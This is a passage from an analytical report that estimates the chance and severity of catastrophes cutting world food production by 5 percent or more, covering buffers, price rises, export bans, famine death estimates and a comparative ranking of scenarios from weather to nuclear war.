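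By the same arithmetic, the world's nitrogen fertilizer supply would have to fall by about a third, over five times the 2026 shortfall, to reduce food production by 5 percent if the cut were spread evenly. In 2026 China could also sell fertilizer to countries that were short of it, whereas after a worldwide loss of electricity no country would have any to spare.

### Black Sea grain

From mid-July 2026, attacks on ships and ports disrupted grain exports from Ukraine and Russia. Shipments from Ukraine's ports around Odesa and Russia's ports on the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov fell from 7.8 million tonnes in September 2025 to under 0.5 million in September 2026, according to FAO figures reported in *UN Sees Global Wheat Trade Falling as Black Sea Shipments Slump* (Good, 2026).

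Exporters found other routes for some shipments. Ukraine's Danube ports handled about a million tonnes of its farm exports in September, and railways carried another 872,000 tonnes. But in early October between 80 and 125 ships were queuing for the canal that links the Danube to the sea, and delays reached two weeks. Russia sent more grain through the Baltic.

If shortfalls continued at September's level for a year, they would keep about 88 million tonnes off the market, or 17 percent of world cereal trade. FAO forecasts that trade will fall by 3.3 percent in the 2026/27 season, or about 17 million tonnes, almost all of it wheat. Because much of the unsold wheat is stuck in Russia and Ukraine, some importers can struggle to buy even while world stocks are at a record.

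The World Bank's food price index reached a three-year high in September, and the Bank expects food to cost 10 percent more in 2026 than in 2025. It attributes the rise to disrupted Black Sea shipping, El Niño, expensive fuel and fertilizer, and demand for biofuels, so the share due to lost shipments is unknown. Its forecast for 2027 assumes that Black Sea shipping recovers. The Bank says grain prices could be 20 percent above its forecast if the conflicts worsen and the weather does more damage than expected.

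This does not count as a production shock, because farmers had already harvested the grain. It could become one if low prices at home led Russian and Ukrainian farmers to plant less.

### The estimate for the comparison

The table multiplies the chance of each trigger by the chance that it would cut world production by 5 percent. All the figures in the third column and in the row for cyberattacks are guesses.

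| Trigger | Chance per year of the event | Chance that it costs 5% of production | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm as strong as 1859 | 0.4% | 1 in 20 | 0.02% |
| High-altitude detonation outside a full-scale war | 0.05% | 1 in 10 | 0.005% |
| Cyberattack on many grids | Unknown | Unknown | 0.02% |
| Pandemic as severe as 1918 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| Fertilizer shock like that of 2026 | 10% | 1 in 500 | 0.02% |
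| **Total** | | | **0.08%** |

The 10 percent figure for fertilizer shocks reflects price spikes in 2008, 2021–22 and 2026. The entry gives separate severities for a loss confined to one large region and a worldwide loss, because the regional loss is much more likely.

| Measure | Failures of electricity, fertilizer supply and trade |
|---|---|
| Chance per year of losing more than 5% | About 0.08% (plausible range 0.01 to 0.5%) |
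| Share of production lost in the worst year | 5 to 10% if one or two very large producers lose power, 30 to 45% if the whole world does |
| Duration | One to two years for a regional loss, several years for a worldwide one |
| Strength of the evidence | Moderate that a worldwide loss of industry would far exceed 5%, weak for its exact size and for the likelihood |

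## From a lost harvest to hunger

Two disasters that destroy the same share of the world's crops can leave very different numbers of people hungry. Either the grain in storage or the grain used for animal feed and fuel would be enough to cover a 10 percent loss for at least a year. Whether the poorest people would get any of it depends on prices, their incomes and what exporting governments decide.

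### How much slack the food system has

The table gives the approximate size of each buffer. Cereals supply about 64 percent of crop calories, so a third of the cereal harvest counts as 21 percent of those calories.

| Buffer | Share of a normal year's crop calories | How soon it helps | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal stocks | 21% | At once | Until they run out |
| Grain fed to animals | 16 to 21% | Within months | As long as feed crops grow |
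| Grain for fuel and industry | Up to 16% | Within months | As long as those crops grow |
| Less waste | About 3%, if cereal losses fell by a third | Within months | Indefinitely |
| More output from farms elsewhere | 2 to 3% | Mostly at the next harvest | As long as the weather there is normal |
| Food made without farms | Almost nothing at first, possibly most of a rich country's needs later | One to two years | As long as gas or wood lasts |

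The four months' supply of cereal in store would last much longer if it were used only as food. Richards (2025) calculated in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* how long the United States could live on stored food if every crop died. In September, just before the maize and soya harvests, the stores would last 21 to 22 months at 2,100 kilocalories per person per day, provided that Americans wasted less and used no grain for feed or fuel. In December they would last almost 70 months. Most countries store much less per person.

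Unlike stocks, livestock feed is available again after every harvest. Denkenberger and Pearce estimated in 2016 that replacing it could cover an 18 percent shortfall. They took grain to be about half of the world's calorie production, and livestock to eat 35 percent of the grain:

0.50 × 35% = 17.5%.

With cereals at 64 percent of crop calories and animals eating about a third of those cereals, the result is 21 percent. Both figures assume that the animals eat something else. Denkenberger and Pearce suggest crop residues, fallen leaves and manure for cattle, discarded food for pigs and chickens, and protein from bacteria that grow on natural gas. Without these substitutes, farmers would have to slaughter much of their livestock, and people would lose the meat, milk and eggs. Those foods return roughly an eighth of the calories in the feed, so the 18 percent would shrink to about 16.

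Governments could quickly free some of the grain used for fuel by suspending the laws that require ethanol in petrol. The gain would be well below 16 percent, because distilleries already sell about a third of their maize as animal feed and some industrial grain ends up in food.

Cutting waste would save the most food in rich countries. Richards assumes that Americans could cut consumer waste from about 33 percent of their food to 13 percent. They would then eat 87 of every 100 calories they buy instead of 67, so the same supply would feed about 30 percent more people. But the saved food would help a household in Malawi only if it lowered the world price or somebody shipped it there.

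Farmers elsewhere can also grow more. Martin, Nia and Vos (2025), in *Global Food Security Impacts of Extreme Weather Events*, simulated a 25 percent fall in farm productivity across Europe and North America, which account for 23 percent of world farm production. The direct loss is close to 6 percent, but world crop output fell by only 2.9 percent because higher prices led other farmers to produce more. Cropland grew by 0.6 percent, so most of the extra output came from farming existing fields more intensively. In the model, farmers respond within the same year, which is too optimistic. A farmer who has already sown a crop can add fertilizer but cannot plant more until the next season, so the first year's loss would probably be closer to 6 percent than to 3.

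### Food made without farms

Nuclear winter could destroy most of the harvest for years, and extra planting and less waste would not make up for a loss that large. Richards therefore studied an extreme case in which all farming ends at once but factories and power plants keep running.

The best option he found was to grow edible bacteria on natural gas, which companies already do on an industrial scale to make animal feed. Feeding the US population this way would take about 16 percent of the country's gas production, 6 percent of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. Growing crops indoors under lamps instead would take almost seven times the electricity the country generates.

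Wood is another source of food, because factories can break its fibres down into sugar. Ethanol plants, breweries and paper mills converted to make this sugar could in theory supply 52 percent of American calories in a year. Richards counts on only about three months' worth of food from them, because some would be hard to convert. Mushrooms grown on wood are more nutritious than the sugar, but they need 15 to 25 times as much wood per calorie.

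Richards concludes that the United States could probably build the bacteria factories before its food ran out, but with little room for error if the disaster struck in September. The bacteria do not provide complete nutrition, so people would need other foods or supplements. He chose the United States because it is among the countries best placed to succeed, so his result does not show whether countries with small reserves and little heavy industry could do the same.

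Covering a 10 percent shortfall would mean feeding about 820 million people, a tenth of the world's population. This would cost roughly $1.3 trillion at Richards's cost per person and use about a tenth of the world's natural gas. The factories would take too long to build to help after a single bad summer, but they would be useful in a disaster that lasted several years.

Denkenberger and Pearce estimated that, with the preparation that existed in 2016, such foods had only a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of feeding everyone after a 10 percent loss. They put the chance at 1 to 10 percent with an international plan, and at 3 to 30 percent if researchers also tested the foods. These estimates are judgements, as the wide ranges suggest, but it is reasonable to expect untested foods to fail more often.

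### Hoarding and export bans

A shortage grows when people and governments try to protect themselves from it. If every country tried to add one month's consumption to its reserves in the same year, demand would rise by about 8 percent. That is more than the world lost in its worst harvest since 1961.

Export bans have a similar effect. India, Vietnam, Egypt and China all restricted food exports in 2008, when the world's harvest was nowhere near 10 percent short. Zhu and colleagues' trade model includes a milder restriction, under which a country that has to draw on its reserves may not increase its exports.

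If an exporter feeds its own people first, its exports can fall by a much larger percentage than its harvest. For example, a country might normally harvest 100 units, keep 75 and export 25. If it loses 20 units and still keeps 75, it exports only 5, a fall of 80 percent. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) assumes that exports fall only in proportion to yields, so its estimates of lost imports are probably too low.

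Bans also raise prices for everyone who still buys on the open market. In the earlier example, a 5 percent shortfall raised prices by 67 percent with an elasticity of demand of −0.1. If governments keep home prices steady for half of world consumption, people there eat as much as before. Everyone else must cut consumption by 10 percent, and the price they pay nearly triples.

Each government has a reason to do this, but it can harm even the countries that do it. *Implications of food trade policy for domestic and international food price volatility* (Martin, Mamun and Minot, 2025) found that shielding home markets from world prices makes domestic prices more volatile in almost every country. Zambia banned maize exports during the 2015–16 El Niño because officials feared a failed harvest, and poor farmers who had maize to sell earned less.

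### The same yield loss in rich and poor countries

Martin, Nia and Vos also simulated the same 25 percent loss in South Asia and in eastern and southern Africa. They used a general equilibrium model, which calculates the prices at which supply matches demand in every market at once. They then applied the resulting changes in prices, wages and farm output to survey data on about 300,000 households. They counted a person as undernourished if the household's income was too low to pay for an adequate diet.

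| Result in the year of the loss | 25% loss in South Asia and eastern and southern Africa | 25% loss in Europe and North America |
|---|---|---|
| World crop output | −3.3% | −2.9% |
| World farm prices | +5.6% | +11.2% |
| Real farm income in the regions hit | −8.8% | +5.7% |
| Real national income in the regions hit | −4.9% | −1.0% |
| Share of the world's people undernourished | +1.8 to 2.0 points | 0 to +0.2 points |

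The two losses of world output are nearly equal, and prices rise twice as much when the loss is in the rich countries. Yet the loss in the poor countries leaves about 160 million more people undernourished, while the loss in the rich countries has little effect on the world total, because the two affect incomes differently. American farmers sell less grain but at much higher prices, so their income rises. Indian farmers lose 7.6 percent of their real income, and their neighbours who buy food pay 8.3 percent more for it. Undernourishment rises by 3.7 percentage points in India, 7.7 in Pakistan and 10.5 in Bangladesh.

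After a loss in Europe and North America, many farmers in poor countries gain from the higher prices. Eastern and southern Africa is the main exception because its farmers have little capacity to expand. According to Food Security Portal, 25 million more people there would be undernourished, but the paper's own results imply far fewer. Undernourishment rises by 0.43 percentage points in eastern Africa and 0.19 in southern Africa. Even if the larger increase applied to 700 million people, it would add only about 3 million.

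The figure of 160 million is also uncertain because it depends on how easily buyers switch between home-grown and imported food. The model's usual settings come from periods when prices changed little, and they gave implausible results for so large a shock, such as maize prices rising by 48 percent in India while the world price rose by 4 percent. Martin and colleagues therefore made switching five times as easy in the regions hit by the loss. With the usual settings, Indian farmers' real income rises by 6.9 percent instead of falling by 7.6 percent, because the higher price more than makes up for the smaller crop. Families who buy their food would then suffer more, and the paper does not give the effect on total hunger. A loss in poor countries is still likely to do more harm, since more people there live close to hunger, but the size of the effect on hunger could be quite different.

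The simulations leave out export bans and other government responses, which would probably make both cases worse. If they were included, a loss in the exporting countries might look less harmless. Martin and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a 10 percent cut in world exports of wheat, maize and rice reduced the calorie intake of at least 55 million poor people by 5 percent.

### How far prices would rise

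Denkenberger and Pearce, citing the UK–US taskforce on extreme weather, expect a 10 percent loss of world food production to roughly triple the price of grain. Lloyd's *Food System Shock* (2015) describes a scenario in which losses of 7 to 11 percent in the four main crops push wheat, maize and soya beans to four times their average price over the 20 years before the 2007–08 price shock. Grain was cheap in those years, so the rise from a more recent price would be smaller.

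Martin and colleagues' results suggest much smaller price increases. They did not simulate a 10 percent fall in world output, but extrapolating from the ratios between output and price in their two scenarios gives a price rise of about 20 to 50 percent.

A poor family that spends 30 percent of its income on grain would have to spend 45 percent to buy the same amount after a 50 percent price rise. If the price tripled, it would have to spend 90 percent, leaving 10 percent for everything else, including other food, rent and medicine.

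The higher predictions fit the record of past price spikes, which Jones and Hiller, in *Review of the responses to food production shocks*, compiled for the taskforce. They compared prices in each spike with the five years before it:

| Crop | 1973 | 1983 | 1988 | 1995–96 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | +150% | No spike | +50% | +100% | +150% |
| Maize | +150% | +100% | +100% | +150% | +250% |
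| Soya beans | +200% | +100% | +100% | +50% | +200% |

The harvest explains only part of these rises. Prices rose much more in 1973 and 2008 than in 1988, the year of the largest production shock. Jones and Hiller attribute the difference to export restrictions, countries rebuilding low stocks, growing demand for biofuel and a weak dollar. The figures are approximate. They show the maize price doubling in 1983, but the American price rose only 26 percent that season.

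The lower predictions are based on how buyers and sellers behave in ordinary years, when prices change little and governments seldom intervene. The model also assumes that farmers can expand at once, and it averages prices over a year and across all farm products. The record of past spikes includes the effects of panic and export bans, and it covers single grains at bad moments. These differences explain much of the gap between the lower and higher predictions.

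The American drought of 1988 offers a test between the two. The taskforce put the loss in such a year at 12 percent of the world's maize, and Jones and Hiller have the price doubling. That implies a price elasticity of

ln(0.88) / ln(2) = −0.18.

At that elasticity, a 10 percent loss would raise the price by about 77 percent. This estimate comes from only one event and one crop, but a rise of 50 to 100 percent seems the best guess for a 10 percent loss when stocks are ample and exporters keep selling. The price could plausibly triple if stocks are low or several large exporters impose bans. Rice is more likely than other grains to triple in price because countries trade so little of it.

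### When the loss lasts longer than a year

A second poor harvest does more harm than the first because families have already spent their savings, and some have sold the animals they plough with. In 2007, drought in Lesotho cut the country's maize harvest by 40 percent, while South Africa, which supplies much of Lesotho's food, had its second below-average harvest in a row. South African maize cost 41 percent more than the year before. One in five people in Lesotho needed emergency aid, and many small farmers who usually sold maize had to buy it.

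Martin and colleagues tested this by assuming that the disaster in the poor regions also destroyed farm assets such as livestock, fences and water systems, which removed about 12 percent of farms' capacity the next year. Undernourishment in the first year then rose by 2.5 percentage points worldwide instead of 2.0. Hunger returned to normal a year later without the damage to farms, but with it about 27 million extra people were still undernourished in the second year and 11 million in the fourth.

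Those simulations assume that good weather returns after a year, which would not happen in a nuclear winter. Grain stocks can fill a gap only once, and the feed crops would fail too.

### How many people would die

Denkenberger and Pearce made the best-known estimate of deaths from a 10 percent shortfall, with a median of 400 million and a 95 percent range from 20 million to 2 billion. They chose a few anchor points and fitted a gamma distribution, which has a long tail towards high values, rather than modelling a famine.

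- **The upper end** matches an estimate that 2 billion people would be at risk of starvation after a regional nuclear war. Many people at risk would survive.
- **The median** starts from the 870 million people who were then chronically malnourished. Denkenberger and Pearce reasoned that these people could quickly starve, but that 400 million deaths would free a significant amount of food for everyone else.
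- **The lower end** reflects generous aid. They thought near-zero deaths unlikely, because even well-fed countries might fail to get food to everyone and malnutrition makes people more vulnerable to disease.

The reasoning behind the median is weak. Poor people eat perhaps 1,800 kilocalories a day, while the world's farms grow about 5,300 per person. The deaths of 400 million people would therefore free less than 2 percent of crop calories and leave most of a 10 percent gap unfilled. A modest cut in animal feed would fill the gap without anyone dying.

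The paper's footnote on the curve also contains an error, probably a misprint. It gives a shape of 1.1 and a scale of 1 billion, which would put the median near 800 million, but a scale of half a billion reproduces the published figures.

The range also combines shortfalls that last one year, as after a drought, with others that last more than ten years, as after a nuclear war, so one number cannot represent both.

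Other evidence suggests a much lower toll for a single bad year. The same paper cites 6.5 million deaths a year from hunger-related causes among the roughly 870 million malnourished, or about 0.75 percent. Applied to the 160 million in the simulation by Martin and colleagues, that rate gives

160 million × 0.75% = 1.2 million

extra deaths. This is probably too low for a 10 percent loss, since the simulated loss was only 3.3 percent and people die faster in an acute famine than from chronic hunger.

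The Second World War, when food per person fell by 5 to 12 percent, is a harsher comparison. Hunger and related disease killed perhaps 20 million people, nearly 1 percent of the world's population. The same share today would be about 70 million. Those deaths occurred over several years, and some resulted from blockades and deliberate starvation. Most countries were also poorer than they are now and had fewer ways to move food.

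A 10 percent loss lasting one year is therefore more likely to kill between one million and a few tens of millions of people than 400 million. Hundreds of millions of deaths become plausible if the loss lasts for years and exporters stop selling. A nuclear war could cause much larger losses. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Their estimates assume that international food trade stops.

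## Ranking the scenarios by likelihood and severity

Extreme weather is the most likely cause of a 5 percent loss of world food production. Full-scale nuclear war is much less likely but could destroy most of the harvest for years. Which is the greater danger depends on how one combines likelihood with severity. The ranking of most other scenarios depends on guesses that could be wrong by a factor of five or more.

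### The nine entries side by side

| Scenario | Chance per year of losing more than 5% (plausible range) | Share of production lost in the worst year | Duration | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather in several farming regions | 1.5% (0.5 to 4%) | 5 to 8% | One year, occasionally two | Strong near 5%, weak above 10% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 0.2% (0.05 to 1%) | 20 to 40% with 1,000 city strikes, about 90% with 4,400, perhaps 5 to 10% if little soot rises | Five to twelve years | Strong that the loss exceeds 5%, weak for its size and likelihood |
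| Volcanic eruptions | 0.1% (0.03 to 0.25%) | 5 to 12% | One to three years | Moderate for frequency, weak for the crop loss |
| Failures of electricity, fertilizer supply and trade | 0.08% (0.01 to 0.5%) | 5 to 10% if regional, 30 to 45% if worldwide | One to two years if regional, several if worldwide | Moderate that a worldwide failure far exceeds 5%, weak otherwise |
| Crop pests, diseases and weeds | 0.07% (0.01 to 0.5%) | 5 to 10% | One to three years | Strong that sudden global losses are rare, weak for the exceptions |
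| Regional nuclear war | 0.05% (0.005 to 0.3%) | 5 to 11% with 100 small weapons, up to 50% with 500 larger ones | Four to ten years | Moderate for the effect of the soot, weak for its amount and for the likelihood |
| Abrupt climate change | 0.05% (0.01 to 0.2%), near zero for two decades | 5 to 9% | A decade or more | Weak |
| The loss of pollinators | Below 0.01%, no published estimate | About 5% | One to three years for calories | Moderate for the size, weak for the likelihood |
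| Asteroid impacts | 0.0001% (0.00001 to 0.0005%) | 5 to 25%, more above 740 metres | Two to four years | Strong that the chance is tiny, weak for the crop loss |

Together, the scenarios have about a 2 percent chance per year of causing a loss above 5 percent of global production, or about one such loss every 50 years. Weather accounts for nearly three-quarters of that chance. The other causes together add about 0.55 percentage points, or one event in 180 years.

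Weather's first place is fairly secure, because even the bottom of its range is above the central estimate for every other scenario. Full-scale nuclear war is probably second. The estimates for the next five scenarios all lie between 0.05 and 0.1 percent, and their ranges overlap so much that their order means very little.

### Earlier comparisons

In 2015, Denkenberger and Pearce made an early comparison of nine scenarios by likelihood and severity. They rated the four "super" organisms, the loss of all bees, abrupt climate change and three disasters that block sunlight, but not bad weather.

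A year later it was the largest item in their total. They estimated the yearly chance of events that would each remove about 10 percent of world food production:

| Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Eruption the size of Tambora | 0.1% |
| Accidental full-scale nuclear war | 0.2% |
| Abrupt regional cooling | 0.1% |
| Extreme weather | About 1% |
| **Sum** | **1.4%** |

They chose a 95 percent range of 0.3 to 3 percent a year rather than using this sum directly. The lower end combines the probabilities of the eruption and the nuclear war, and the upper end leaves room for risks that nobody had quantified. The curve they fitted to that range has a median of 0.95 percent and a mean of 1.1 percent, which they summarised as about 1 percent, slightly below the sum.

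The 0.2 percent estimate for nuclear war is the mean of a range from 0.01 to 1 percent. The mean is higher than the median, 0.1 percent, because a few very high possible values pull it up. The mean is the right figure for calculating expected losses, but readers often mistake it for the most likely value.

Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues (2015), in *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes*, compared the likelihood of events that block sunlight. They estimated that an eruption the size of Toba happens about once in 100,000 years, that an equally destructive asteroid or comet impact is two to five times rarer, and that nuclear war of any kind has a 0.01 to 1 percent chance of happening each year. Even the lowest nuclear estimate is ten times the annual probability of a Toba-sized eruption.

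Two papers from 2025 give chances per century. The forecasts that Wescombe and colleagues report, of more than 10 percent each for a large eruption, a nuclear war and an AMOC collapse, are chances of the events and not of a 5 percent loss of food. Jehn and colleagues cite the 80 percent figure for a weather shock of 10 percent or more and calculate that the chance of at least one catastrophe of any kind this century is over 90 percent. If the causes are independent, the others must then have at least a 50 percent chance between them, since

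1 − (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.90.

That is about 0.7 percent a year for the causes other than weather, compared with 0.4 percent in the 2016 sum.

Another method is to ask experts to score threats. In *Research priorities for global food security under extreme events*, Mehrabi, Delzeit and colleagues (2022) asked 69 food experts to name one threat each for the next two decades. They condensed the answers into 32 threats, which the same experts scored for probability and impact. The researchers adjusted the scores because some people rate everything highly. The top threats included simultaneous heat and drought in sub-Saharan Africa, growing demand for water, falling incomes among the poor, and armed conflict.

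The panel was judging a question broader than production losses, since falling incomes cause hunger without any loss of production. Its five-point scale also compresses large differences. Weather is about 15,000 times as likely as an asteroid impact to cause a 5 percent loss, but it can score at most five times as high. Expert scores are useful for finding threats that modellers have missed, but they cannot replace probabilities.

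### Converting the odds and testing them

Some of these sources give the chance per year and others the chance per century. Rearranging the compounding formula from the section on extreme weather turns a chance *P* over *n* years into a constant yearly chance *p*:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

A 1 percent chance each year equals a 63 percent chance over a century, and an 80 percent chance over a century equals 1.6 percent a year. Dividing 80 by 100 gives 0.8 percent, half the correct figure. Dividing this way works only for small chances, such as 10 percent a century. The phrase "this century" is also ambiguous. If the 80 percent applies only to the 75 years left in 2025, the yearly chance is 2.1 percent.

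When the yearly chance changes over time, the calculation must use a separate figure for each year. If the yearly chance of a weather loss above 5 percent stayed at 1.5 percent, the chance of at least one such loss between 2027 and 2100 would be 67 percent. If the yearly chance rose to 4 percent after 2040, the chance of at least one would be 93 percent.

The same formula can test a claimed likelihood against past harvests. World crop calories never fell more than 10 percent below trend between 1961 and 2023. If the chance of such a loss is *p* each year, the chance of 63 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁶³.

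| Claimed chance per year of a 10% loss | Where the figure comes from | Chance per century | Chance of 63 years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Bottom of the 2016 range | 26% | 83% |
| 1% | The 2016 headline | 63% | 53% |
| 1.6% | 80% a century from weather | 80% | 36% |
| 2.3% | 90% a century from all causes | 90% | 23% |
| 3% | Top of the 2016 range | 95% | 15% |
| 8% | Top of a range published in 2022 | Over 99.9% | 0.5% |

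Only the last claim, from *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), is clearly inconsistent with the record. If a 10 percent loss had a 3 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of 63 years without one would be about one in seven, which is low but not low enough to reject the 3 percent claim.

Bayes' rule gives a more precise answer. It weights each rate in the 2016 range by the probability of going 63 years without such a loss at that rate. This lowers the mean from 1.1 to about 0.9 percent a year and the top of the range from 3 to about 2.2 percent, but barely changes the bottom. The adjustment may count the evidence twice, because Denkenberger and Pearce already knew when they chose the range that no such loss had happened in recent decades.

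The same test applies to the estimates for a 5 percent loss. For the eight causes other than weather, a combined rate of 0.55 percent a year gives a 71 percent chance of no event in 63 years, so the record is consistent with that rate. The record cannot test the weather estimate in the same way, because that estimate is partly based on it.

Jehn and colleagues found that few countries had their worst harvest between 2020 and 2023, and inferred from the rate in earlier decades that many more large shocks would come before 2030. But if shocks in different years are independent, the rest of the decade should bring only its usual number, with no extra shocks to make up for the quiet start.

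### How the order changes with the ranking rule

Ranking by the chance of crossing 5 percent gives weather first place, but it treats a 5.5 percent loss and a 90 percent loss as equally bad. Expected loss takes the size into account by multiplying it by the chance. With figures that often appear in the literature, a weather shock with a 1 percent chance and a 10 percent loss costs

0.01 × 10% = 0.1%

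of a year's food in an average year, and a nuclear war with a 0.2 percent chance and a 90 percent loss costs 0.18 percent. Nuclear war moves ahead even though it is five times less likely.

Both of those losses are high. A 10 percent weather loss probably has a chance well below 0.5 percent a year at present, and a 90 percent loss would take thousands of city strikes and a great deal of soot. The next table therefore uses one typical loss for each scenario. For full-scale nuclear war it is 40 percent, a weighted average of a 30 percent loss (half the weight), a 90 percent loss (a quarter) and an 8 percent loss (a quarter, in case little soot rises). For failures of electricity and supply it is 10 percent, assuming nine in ten would be regional. The weights for both scenarios are guesses.

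Losses after the worst year matter too. If the loss starts at its worst and shrinks to zero in equal steps over *D* years, then

total loss = worst-year loss × (*D* + 1) / 2.

Baum and colleagues consider a hypothetical disaster in which farms at first produce only 25 percent of the food people need, and output recovers by 5 percentage points a year. The shortfall starts at 75 percent and averages 40 percent over 15 years, so it totals six years' worth of food.

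The last two columns of the table give the expected loss over a century, in days of normal world crop production. For weather, the calculation is 0.015 × 0.06 × 365 × 100, or 33 days.

| Scenario | Typical worst-year loss | Years | Expected loss, worst year only | Expected loss, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 40% | 8 | 29 days | 131 days |
| Extreme weather | 6% | 1 | 33 days | 33 days |
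| Regional nuclear war | 15% | 7 | 2.7 days | 11 days |
| Abrupt climate change | 7% | 10 | 1.3 days | 7 days |
| Failures of electricity, fertilizer supply and trade | 10% | 2 | 2.9 days | 4.4 days |
| Volcanic eruptions | 7% | 2 | 2.6 days | 3.8 days |
| Crop pests, diseases and weeds | 7% | 2 | 1.8 days | 2.7 days |
| The loss of pollinators | 5% | 2 | Under 0.2 days | Under 0.3 days |
| Asteroid impacts | 15% | 3 | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |

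Weather and full-scale nuclear war have nearly equal expected losses in the worst year, but when all years are counted, the expected loss from nuclear war is four times as large. This lead is fairly robust to the likelihood of war. Even at the bottom of its range, 0.05 percent a year, nuclear war equals weather's central estimate of 33 days. The lead is less robust to assumptions about soot. If every such war cut harvests by only 8 percent at first, and the losses lasted five years in all, the figure for nuclear war would fall to about 18 days and weather would rank first again.

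Expected loss also understates the severity of large disasters, because stocks and animal feed can cover much of a small shortfall but not of a large one. Suppose a weather shock that cut production by 6 percent killed 10 million people, which is a high estimate, and famine after a full-scale nuclear war killed 1 billion, a fifth of Xia and colleagues' estimate for the largest war. Expected deaths would then be 150,000 a year from weather and 2 million a year from nuclear war.

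Ranking by the worst case puts asteroids first, since one several kilometres wide could stop farming worldwide for a time. Such impacts are so rare that this ranking has little practical use, so the rule needs a minimum likelihood. If the minimum is one event in 10,000 years, full-scale nuclear war ranks first with a 90 percent loss, because a quarter of its 0.2 percent annual probability is still one event in 2,000 years. A worldwide electricity failure, at roughly 0.008 percent a year, falls just below the minimum.

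If the cut-off is once in 100,000 years, a Toba-sized eruption also qualifies, but nobody knows where it would rank, because simulations give different estimates of how much it would cool the planet.

In 2022, Denkenberger and colleagues used a fourth rule, the damage to humanity's long-term future. They ran their model with two sets of inputs, one that Denkenberger chose, drawing partly on a survey of risk researchers, and one that his co-author Anders Sandberg chose. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

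| Input | Denkenberger's range | Sandberg's range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of a 10% food shortfall | 1 to 8% | 0.5 to 1.5% |
| Chance per year of full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 0.006 to 2% | 0.02 to 1.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost after a 10% shortfall | 0.03 to 40% | 0.001 to 0.1% |
| Share lost after a full-scale nuclear war | 1 to 90% | 5 to 10% |

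Multiplying the middle values, taken on a logarithmic scale, gives opposite rankings. With Denkenberger's inputs, 10 percent shortfalls do about three times as much long-term damage as nuclear war, while with Sandberg's, nuclear war does about 140 times as much as the shortfalls. Using means would change these ratios, but the disagreement is mostly about whether a food shortage that most people survive could permanently damage civilisation, which harvest data cannot show.

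### Errors that spoil comparisons

Writers often use the same label for different thresholds. According to Green Review's *Food production shocks 'will happen more often because of extreme weather'* (2015), the taskforce's once-a-century shock was a fall of 5 to 7 percent in maize, soya, wheat and rice production. If production of other crops stayed normal, this would be a loss of 3.3 to 4.6 percent of all crop calories. The 10 percent loss that later papers took from the taskforce is two to three times that all-crop figure.

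The "10 percent shortfall" that Denkenberger and colleagues use has a similar problem, because it covers any loss from 3 to 30 percent. They describe losses of that size as greater than any in the past half-century, but output fell more than 3 percent short of trend in about six of the 63 years that Jehn and colleagues examined, or 10 percent of the time. Even Denkenberger's highest estimate of the likelihood, 8 percent a year, is too low if the label means a loss above 3 percent, but it is too high if the label means a loss above 10 percent.

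Mixing peak losses with averages can change a ranking too. Suppose an eruption cuts harvests by 12, 8 and 4 percent over three years. Its peak loss is 12 percent, but its five-year average is 4.8 percent, too low for a list of events above 5 percent. Studies of regional nuclear war often report five-year averages. Baum and colleagues give a 20 percent fall in American maize for the first five years after such a war and 10 percent for the next five. Comparing that 20 percent with a drought's worst year would understate the war's relative severity.

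Double counting is easiest when one disaster can cause another. A full-scale nuclear war would probably include high-altitude explosions that damage power grids. If half of such wars did, and an analyst also counted them as electricity failures, the electricity entry would rise from 0.08 to 0.18 percent a year and move from fourth place to third, although the actual danger would be the same. A slow AMOC collapse could also be double counted, because most of its harm would come from making ordinary bad-weather years worse.

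Treating disasters as independent when they tend to occur together overstates the chance of at least one. The 2025 calculation implies an 80 percent chance per century of a weather shock and a 50 percent chance of a disaster from any other cause. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 90 percent and the chance of both is 40 percent. If the other disasters happened only in centuries that also had a weather shock, the chance of at least one would be 80 percent and the chance of both 50 percent. Such links therefore make a century with no disasters more likely, and also one with several.

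A long disaster is likely to overlap with bad weather even if the two are unrelated. Losses above 3 percent occur in about one year in ten, so the chance of at least one during an eight-year nuclear winter is 57 percent. Jehn and colleagues point out that a global shock would add to the normal variation in harvests. A disaster too small to reach the 5 percent threshold alone could therefore still cross it in a bad year. If harvests vary from year to year with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percent, which fits the harvest record, an eruption that cuts production by 4 percent would push the total loss past 5 percent about one time in three.

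Finally, a table presents guesses and measured rates in the same way. The estimated chance of a large eruption is based on 69 eruptions recorded in polar ice. The estimate for a crop epidemic is based on four near misses and a guess that one outbreak in 100 would become a global disaster. If the right figure were one in 20, the yearly chance would be 0.36 percent, and crop epidemics would rank second, ahead of nuclear war.

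Caveats tend to disappear as figures pass from one publication to the next. PreventionWeb's *Extreme weather and resilience of the global food system* describes the taskforce's estimate as a preliminary analysis of limited data. Jehn and colleagues called their figures for a whole century highly uncertain, but readers are more likely to remember "over 90 percent".

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that farming improves faster than the threats grow. World cereal yields have nearly doubled since 1980 despite warming, and forecasts suggest they will rise another 25 to 150 percent by 2050. Because output grows by about 1.5 percent a year, a 5 percent shortfall would only reduce it to its level of three years earlier, when most people had enough to eat. Chen and colleagues found that weather-related yield shocks have become rarer for wheat and soya beans since the 1960s and stayed about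 level for maize, while shocks from other causes have declined in nearly every breadbasket.

Rising yields are good evidence against claims that slow warming will starve the world. They are weaker evidence that the world can absorb a sudden loss, because demand grows along with the harvest. When a shock arrives, there are more people, livestock and ethanol plants to supply than there were three years earlier. The loss in 1988 was about this size, and the price of maize doubled.

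Weather caused a larger share of yield shocks in 1991–2020 than in 1961–1990 because shocks from other causes declined faster. Once farmers have dealt with most of those other causes, reducing yield shocks further will depend on coping with the weather. Better farming also does nothing to prevent wars or volcanic eruptions.

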